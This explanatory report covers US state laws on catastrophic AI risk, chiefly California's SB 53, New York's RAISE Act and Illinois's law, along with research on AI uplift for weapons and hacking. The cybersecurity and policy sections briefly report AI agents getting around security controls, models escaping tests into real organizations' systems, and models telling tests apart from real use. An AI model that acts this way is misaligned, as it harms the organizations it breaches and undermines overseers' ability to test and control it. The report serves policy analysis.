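# State laws and bills against the use of AI for weapons and other threats to public safety

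## What are states trying to prevent, and why are states acting?

Several US states have passed or are considering laws meant to keep artificial intelligence from contributing to mass violence. California and New York enacted laws in 2025 governing the companies that build the most capable AI models, and Illinois followed in July 2026. California has also passed a law on made-to-order DNA, and its legislators introduced a stronger set of AI bills in December 2026. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so for now these state laws are the country's closest thing to binding safety rules for AI developers.

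### The harms

Lawmakers worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. (A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) They fear that an AI model could give an untrained person guidance that once required a specialist. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) describes this as "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

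States also want to prevent large cyberattacks, such as a hack that cuts off a region's electricity, and damage done by AI systems that nobody is directing. SB 53 covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It also covers a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), pointed to a recent incident in which hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another organization's systems.

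States largely agree on which AI risks to prevent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six state bills on advanced models. All six address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes committed with minimal human control. Most also address loss of control over the AI itself.

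Someone planning a shooting may turn to a chatbot for help, but the harm will usually fall below the threshold at which the laws for model developers apply. In SB 53, that threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. To address lone attackers, states need separate rules about how chatbots respond to people who intend harm.

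### What criminal law already punishes

Making these weapons was a serious crime long before chatbots existed. *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022), section 175 of title 18 of the US Code, allows a life sentence for anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. An attempt, a threat or a conspiracy carries the same penalty, so prosecutors do not have to wait for an attack. Congress passed the original version in 1990 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. In 2001 it added a lesser offense, with up to ten years in prison, for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

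In *Penal Code section 11416*, the California Legislature calls terrorism with weapons of mass destruction "a significant public safety concern." *Section 11417* (2023) defines these weapons broadly, to include chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological agents, the deliberate release of industrial chemicals, and aircraft or vehicles used as destructive weapons. Section 11418, which FindLaw reproduces, sets penalties of 4, 8 or 12 years in prison for making or possessing such a weapon without lawful authority, and life for using one against people in a form that may cause widespread, disabling illness or injury. Anyone who uses biotechnology to create a new or more virulent pathogen for such an attack faces 4, 8 or 12 years and a fine of up to $250,000.

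These criminal laws apply to the person who handles the weapon. A company whose model answered that person's questions possesses no pathogen, and it probably did not "knowingly" develop one unless it knew what the user was doing. The new state laws place duties on AI developers, and on firms that supply DNA, before anyone commits a crime. The case for acting early is that prison is a weak deterrent to an attacker who expects to die and punishment cannot undo an epidemic, while a small number of developers can change what their models will do for every user at once.

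Industry groups have doubts about shifting responsibility from users to developers. In December 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned about bills that could make developers broadly liable for what their users do, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). Its state policy director, Megan Stokes, wants safeguards that hold "appropriate actors accountable for harmful conduct." This objection applies less to SB 53, which mostly requires developers to assess risks, publish how they manage them and report serious incidents, and does not make them liable for each crime a customer commits.

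### Some terms

These laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication, and is usually abbreviated as FLOP, for floating-point operation. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, although people sometimes read FLOP as operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed. A computer that performed a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach 10^26.

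Legislators chose computing power because developers can measure it and because models with more training have tended to be more capable, but it is a rough guide to danger. In SB 53's findings, legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most leading companies keep their weights secret and let customers use the model over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and alter them. The developer can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them, and a skilled user can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

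Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than without it. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they often use a harmless task that calls for similar skills. Comparing results with and without AI matters because much alarming information is already in libraries and on the web. Similarly, under SB 53, information from an AI model does not count toward catastrophic risk if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than such a model.

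### How states make and enforce these laws

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves most others to the states. The broadest of these state powers is the police power, a state's general authority to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of its residents. States use it to write fire codes and license doctors. A state legislature can also use it to regulate a dangerous product without a constitutional clause that mentions the product.

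State laws must respect constitutional rights such as free speech, and they must not place undue burdens on trade between states. A valid federal law also overrides any state law that conflicts with it, a rule called preemption. Congress can go further and bar states from legislating on a subject at all, but whether the federal government can or should do that for AI is in dispute.

A legislator introduces a bill. A committee holds hearings and often rewrites the text, and then the full chamber votes. The other chamber repeats these steps, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber. If the two chambers pass different versions, they have to agree on one. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto usually takes a large majority of legislators.

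SB 53 shows how much a bill can change before it becomes law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to a California Assembly committee document, amendments required only large developers to write a detailed safety framework, gave companies below $500 million in revenue a lighter form of reporting, and limited some categories of reportable incident to events that actually cause harm. CSIS reports that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July and later removed it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate accepted the final text by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, 2025. The bill became law on September 29.

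The legislative calendar can affect whether a bill passes, because a bill that meets opposition in a short session can run out of time. Utah's 2026 session closed on March 6, while California's ran to the end of August, according to JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). California legislators introduced bills for the next session shortly after taking their oaths in December 2026, although the session starts in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

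The state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, usually enforces these laws. Voters elect the attorney general in most states. Under SB 53, the attorney general enforces a civil penalty, which is a fine with no prison term (Morrison Foerster 2025). Attorneys general can also push for new laws. California's, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor of two of the December 2026 bills, which in California means he is an outside backer of bills that legislators introduced. The US attorney general, a federal official, currently has an opposing task, because President Trump ordered the creation of a federal task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

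### Why states moved first

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). A bipartisan House draft appeared in June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that September. Both drafts would override state laws to some degree. But later in September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the November elections, and in December the House draft still had not been formally introduced.

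State legislators had several reasons not to wait. According to SB 53's findings, the major AI companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. A state law could make this practice mandatory with fairly little political difficulty. That helps explain why, in the comparison by CSIS, the most demanding proposals failed while those close to what companies already did became law.

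A single state's law can also have effects well beyond its borders, because a developer that offers one model across the country is likely to use one set of safety procedures everywhere. Pluribus News made this point in the headline *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard*. Technology companies see the laws' reach as a burden, since each state can write its own definitions and deadlines. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, found that lawmakers in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills that year, and warned that a small company could face a dozen different sets of obligations. That is a fair worry about AI law in general, but it applies much less to the frontier laws, whose computing threshold leaves out nearly all startups.

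Very few of those bills concern weapons or catastrophes. Most deal with subjects such as companion chatbots, insurers' use of AI or data centers' electricity use. States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by July 1, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), and only Illinois was about to add a full frontier-model law. Connecticut had adopted one part of the California and New York approach, protection for frontier developers' employees who report dangers.

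Both parties are interested in regulating AI. Of the laws Brennen counted, 31% had sponsors from both parties, though the share is 7% if only primary sponsors are counted. In 2025, House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, on a motion by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, according to the Cato Institute.

Democrats have played a larger part in legislation on frontier models. All three enacted laws come from states that Democrats run, and SB 53's two listed sponsors were both Democrats. Yet the Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes, according to an Associated Press story that Carrier Management carried in June 2026. Legislators in Republican-led Utah also considered a bill modeled on California's and New York's, but it stalled after the White House sent them a one-sentence memo saying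 it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

### Four kinds of provision

State measures against these harms fall into four groups:

- Duties on model developers, such as writing and publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents and, in Illinois, paying for an outside audit.
- Controls on physical materials, above all checks on who orders made-to-order DNA and what they order.
- Rules on harmful uses, which cover chatbots that assist violence and machines that carry weapons.
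- Emergency powers, so far only in proposed bills, which would let a state agency order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

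## How much does AI help people build weapons or mount attacks?

Current AI models can answer biology and chemistry questions that many specialists cannot, and the best models can break into computer systems. It is much less clear how much they help someone build a weapon. In the largest laboratory trial so far, untrained people with AI finished the lab work no more often than people with only the internet. In computer-based tests, however, AI has helped novices a great deal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now treats its strongest models as able to help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

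### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that a model is tested on. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems in working with viruses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the leading model did better on this test than 94% of expert virologists. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they don't involve people using the AI to carry out a task.

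Companies also hire experts to question a model as an attacker might, which is known as red-teaming. An expert can recognize dangerous advice that a multiple-choice test would miss, but usually can't tell whether an amateur could have found the same advice on the web or would have known how to use it.

A randomized trial estimates how much AI helps by assigning people at random to work with or without it and comparing the results. The group without AI shows how much people can do with public information alone.

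But trials are slow and expensive. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts said that many in the field prefer uplift trials to other kinds of human study. Yet one called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled." Another pointed out that developers update their models too often for researchers to test every version on people.

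Researchers can't ethically or legally test people on real weapons, so they use harmless substitute tasks, and how well these represent real weapons work can always be disputed. A precise account of where a model helped would also be useful to an attacker, so researchers such as Zhang and colleagues publish overall scores and leave out operational detail. Legislators and most outside scientists therefore have to rely on results they can't fully check.

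### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on biology comes from an eight-week laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

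The volunteers worked alone on five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The other two were to measure small amounts of liquid accurately and to measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

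Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. AI made no detectable difference to this outcome, which the researchers had named in advance as their main one.

The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favor would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% to 62.5%, and met that standard. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

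The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

The volunteers' experience helps explain why the gain was small. The models gave usable step-by-step directions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some laboratory skills are probably easier to learn by watching someone do them than by reading. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it grew more convinced that they were at a disadvantage. Those who used AI most were no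 more successful at growing cells than those who used it least.

The trial doesn't rule out the possibility that AI helps. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The volunteers were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project.

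Most importantly, the models in the trial are now older than every model the leading developers released in 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They mention newer AI tools for biologists that make far fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, which the 2025 models handled poorly when helping the volunteers. People have also had another year to get better at using AI.

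### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues reported a very different result in the same month as Hong and colleagues, using models of the same generation. They gave novices hard biology problems that a person can solve at a desk, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each.

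AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a bit more than a threefold gain. The paper's headline figure, that they became 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

The models working alone often did even better than the novices who used them. Many of the novices evidently didn't make full use of the models, or overruled them when they were right. This matters for forecasts because people can learn to use a tool better even if the tool stays the same.

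AI gave no advantage on one long virology task. The group with AI scored 0.534, and the group without it scored 0.582. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. This suggests that much of AI's value came from finding the right source, although a mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less reliable.

Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the safeguards of the time hardly hindered people. Anthropic has since expanded its safeguards for biology, so the finding may not apply to its current products.

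Models have improved a great deal. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, scored 0.574 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.221. People in both the lab trial and the desk study used models such as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model can't explain the difference between the two results. The likelier explanation is that solving a problem on paper and carrying out the solution in a laboratory take different abilities, and that AI in 2025 helped much more with the first.

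### What developers' thresholds mean

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can run an eight-week trial on it. Many base the decision on capability thresholds. They add protections or hold the model back if tests suggest that it has reached a threshold, or if they can't rule that out.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026, it wrote that a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon." *CB Threat Models*, which summarizes the company's definitions, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background and adds that the weapon must have the potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can in effect replace the very few people who Anthropic believes have the talent to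 develop a new weapon.

The lower threshold describes more possible attackers, with weapons that governments already know about and can prepare for. The higher one describes fewer, better-equipped attackers, with weapons for which there may be no test, treatment or vaccine.

When a company finds that a model has reached a threshold, it is partly deciding to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out the possibility" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a weaker claim than saying that novices with these models succeed, so a company can apply its lower threshold even though the laboratory trial found so little.

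By the fall of 2026, Anthropic was applying the lower threshold, CB-1, to more than just the most powerful model on sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, puts it at CB-1 but not CB-2. The company found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-tier model, as having CB-1 capabilities.

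It has been harder to judge whether models reach the higher threshold, CB-2. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged the model to be below CB-2 but said this judgment was "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had good resources.

In November, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Participants had 16 hours to work on harmless stand-in problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10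 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how original its ideas were and to cite research that had little to do with the problem.

These results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time on reading and calculation but is still poor at judging which ideas would work. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the threshold, but he complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

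Anthropic has also changed the CB-2 threshold, which used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the change a clarification, although its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among its updated thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and so weakens the company's policy. He is right about the wording, since a model could greatly help a capable team without replacing a world-class virologist.

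Outsiders can do little to check the conclusion. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the judgment on that model rested on a few experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that no third party had verified it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests adding warning levels below the top threshold, tied to how far a model removes particular obstacles. Anthropic has already done something a little like this by introducing protections against novel weapons for a model it had placed below CB-2.

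Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon also tie releases to thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and does its own testing. A legislator can't assume that two companies mean the same thing when each reports that a model is below its threshold.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Most of the research is about biology. The broadest study of the other weapons comes from Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used a frontier model that Amazon had not yet released, some used an ordinary search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

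The researchers defined "material" uplift in advance as an improvement that was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who started from nothing and for people who revised an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. When people revised a chemical plan, AI helped somewhat with the non-scientific parts but not with the chemistry. Biology showed the least uplift of the four.

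Experts still rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological ones. These ratings matter legally because SB 53 uses the phrase "expert-level assistance" with such weapons. In Amazon's study, a model could give expert-level instruction without making people's plans much better than a search engine did. A developer that tested only the quality of the answers would therefore overstate the danger, at least as measured by the quality of people's plans.

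Amazon trained the model further on the radiological problem and updated its content filters. When it repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The result is encouraging, although Amazon ran the tests itself.

Gupta and colleagues stress that nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would have worked. The nuclear scenario involved smuggling nuclear material, so it does not show whether AI would help with the far harder job of building a bomb. For chemical weapons, most of the public evidence comes from this study and from company assessments that rely on a few specialists. Legislators who group all four kinds of weapon together are relying on good evidence for one kind and fairly thin evidence for the rest.

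### Cyberattacks

AI's ability to attack computers is easier to test than its ability to help make biological weapons, because researchers can have a model attack real software in a closed environment. An attacker also needs no laboratory or rare materials, so these tests are closer to an actual attack than tests in biology are.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and offered it to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it could not establish a clear practical gain in finding flaws. An attacker needs both abilities, but the gain in exploitation is especially worrying for defenders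 because many organizations are slow to fix flaws that are already public.

Mythos Preview soon had a competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. R&D World compared the two on several tests, including some by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, score | 83.1 | 81.8 |
| ExploitGym, working exploits by the intended route, out of 898 | 157 | 120 |
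| ExploitGym, successes by any route | 226 | 210 |
| UK institute's expert-level tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| UK institute's simulated network, successful attempts in April | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded on the simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The better-performing model varies from test to test, and both companies' models had this ability. A restriction by one developer can give defenders some extra time, probably months.

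Anthropic released the next generation more widely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale in June with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders with some of those safeguards lifted. The company warned that without protections Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage." By September, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reported, though the company saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could invent new kinds of attack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division between a guarded version for everyone and a more permissive one for approved organizations.

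Bengio and colleagues also report that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in real cyber operations. Their evidence comes mostly from AI companies' own security analyses. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems during testing.

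None of this amounts to a catastrophe on the scale the state laws describe. Breaking into a network is one part of cutting off a region's electricity, and the published scores don't measure the other parts. Still, the case that AI makes attackers more capable is stronger for hacking than for any of the weapons.

Testing is getting harder in all these fields. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. A reassuring test score is weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves differently after release.

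### Is knowledge still the main barrier?

Zhang and colleagues think AI may be removing one of the most important historical obstacles to biological weapons, the need for specialized expertise. Designing an experiment or working out why one failed used to take years of training, and a novice can now get competent help with both in an afternoon. On this view, a growing number of people could attempt an attack. They want developers either to show that their models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger protections before release.

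Others see hands-on skill and materials as the real barrier, and the laboratory trial supports their view. The volunteers had capable AI without the usual filters, a working laboratory and eight weeks of paid time, yet about 95% failed at the core tasks. A terrorist would have to do this work in secret, without a supplied laboratory.

Both views can be right, because they fit different attackers. A beginner lacks lab experience, and AI in 2025 could not make up for that. A trained biologist has the experience but may lack time or knowledge of a neighboring field, and the newest models seem best at saving that time and supplying that knowledge. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development." Anthropic's wording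 leaves room for innocent explanations, but these people were not beginners, so the trial's result offers little reassurance about people like them.

Real cases can't show how much AI helps. Even if a suspect consulted a chatbot before an attack, that doesn't prove the answers made the attack possible.

Researchers have tested access to materials less than any other barrier. Hong and colleagues supplied everything their volunteers needed, and the participants in Amazon's study only had to write down how they would obtain materials. A model can explain a great deal about a pathogen, but it can't supply DNA, and a seller who refuses a suspicious order can stop an expert as well as a beginner. States therefore have a reason to control materials as well as models, and that reason grows stronger as models improve.

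## What counts as a catastrophe in these laws, and which developers are covered?

California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophe in almost the same way. A single incident of one of three listed kinds must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The laws apply only to developers of frontier models, and the heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These limits exempt almost every startup. They also exclude some models that could help someone make a weapon, and some kinds of attack that could kill hundreds of people.

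### The definition in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer will "materially contribute" to harm on this scale by developing, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. Much of the law depends on this definition, including which risks a developer has to assess and which misleading statements can bring a fine.

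The definition covers risks, so it can apply before anyone is hurt. Lawyers usually call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated it, and a risk material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. SB 53 sets no probability threshold for either term. A developer that sees a one-in-10,000 chance that its model will contribute to an epidemic has to decide whether that chance is material, and the attorney general may later disagree.

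A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its only or main cause. Legislators needed a phrase like this because a person who makes a weapon with a chatbot's help still chooses the target, finds the materials and does the work. But a developer could argue that the attacker would have managed just as well with a search engine. Researchers test this claim in uplift studies, which have not settled it for biological weapons.

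The casualty threshold is "more than 50," so an attack that seriously injures exactly 50 people doesn't meet it. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, though SB 53 doesn't define a serious injury. Casualties and property damage are separate tests, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million worth of buildings would meet neither.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so it probably includes stolen money and destroyed data. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count, because SB 53 excludes lost equity value. It is less clear whether income that businesses lose in a long power cut counts, because a court might not call a restaurant's lost sales damage to property.

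All the harm must also come from one incident, which matters most for cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimates of cybercrime losses usually cover a whole year, so they aren't directly comparable to SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The paper cites an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or roughly $19,000 each. At that average, an AI model could help with 50,000 separate frauds and the total would still be under $1 billion. Even if the total were far higher, no single fraud would come near the threshold.

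SB 53 doesn't define "incident" either. A self-spreading program that damages thousands of companies over a weekend looks like one incident. If it spread for six months and its makers altered it along the way, lawyers could dispute whether it was one incident or several.

### Three routes to a catastrophe

The harm must also happen in one of three ways. In the first, the model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. SB 53 does not specify the kind of expert or how good the help has to be. In Amazon's study, expert-level instruction often did little to improve people's plans. A developer with similar results would find it hard to deny that its model gives expert-level assistance, but could still argue that the help did not materially contribute to any harm.

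Guns and ordinary explosives are not on the list. A truck bomb can kill more than 100 people, yet a model that helped someone build one would not create a catastrophic risk under this part of the definition. Legislators may have left such bombs out because people have long been able to make them without AI.

The second route covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." Its conduct must be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This wording avoids the question of whether a machine can intend a crime.

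The requirement that an attack lack meaningful human oversight also leaves a large gap. Hacking is the field with the best evidence that AI makes human attackers more capable. But if a criminal uses a model to break into a power company and directs it at each stage, the attack falls outside the definition because a human supervised it, even if the damage passes $1 billion. The law is less clear when a criminal types one instruction and lets an agent run for a week. The instruction is a kind of human involvement, but probably no one would call it meaningful oversight.

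In the third route, the model evades the control of its developer or user. The incident must also cause deaths, injuries or damage above the thresholds. A developer has to consider this risk before any model escapes, because the definition depends on what is foreseeable.

### What the definition excludes

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in "a substantially similar form," which protects a developer whose model repeats a textbook. The public source must be something other than a foundation model (the legal term for a general-purpose AI model), so a company can't defend its chatbot by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

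It is hard to decide what counts as similar. The facts needed for a dangerous project may be public but scattered across 40 scientific papers, and a model can collect them, put them in order and explain why someone's last attempt failed. That explanation is not public, so it would be odd to treat it as substantially similar to the published facts, but a developer has an obvious reason to argue that it is. In the study of novices working at a computer, much of AI's value seemed to come from finding the right source. If that holds more widely, a good deal of the uplift from AI is close to what this exclusion covers.

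Lawful federal government activity, such as a military project that uses a frontier model, doesn't count either. Harm from a frontier model combined with other software is also excluded if the model did not materially contribute to it. If an agent causes harm using an ordinary hacking program, the model's developer has to show that the model's part was minor.

Most of these exclusions were late additions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the exclusions for public information, federal activity and lost equity value among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

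### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as both chambers first passed it, used a different test, "critical harm." Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They amended it in 2026, and the amended *RAISE Act* uses California's definition almost word for word.

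| | New York, as first passed | California, Illinois and New York as amended |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Single incident required | No | Yes |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
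| Crimes by an AI acting alone | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Evading control | Not a separate route | Listed |
| Public information | No exclusion | Excluded |

The amendments strengthened the definition in some respects. They roughly halved the number of casualties required and removed a rule about harm done by a human attacker. Under that rule, such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, if the attack was foreseeable as a "probable consequence," and if the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. This would have helped developers a great deal, because almost no individual attack is a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot that millions of people use. But the new version probably doesn't cover arson by an AI-controlled machine, as the first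 version did, unless it involved a cyberattack, a killing or an assault.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's definition too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical." So a developer can do one assessment for all three.

### Four invented cases

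Suppose a frontier model gives a man detailed, expert help with a toxin, and he releases it in a station and injures 60 people. This probably meets the definition if the model's help made a real difference and at least 51 of the injuries were serious. If 20 of the victims went home from the hospital the same evening, the attack would likely not meet it. New York's first version required 100 victims, so it would not have covered the attack in either case.

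If the same instructions were on a public website in much the same detail, the exclusion for public information would apply, and the attack would not count as a catastrophe, however many people it injured. It could count if the model had also corrected the man's mistakes as he worked, because the website could not do that.

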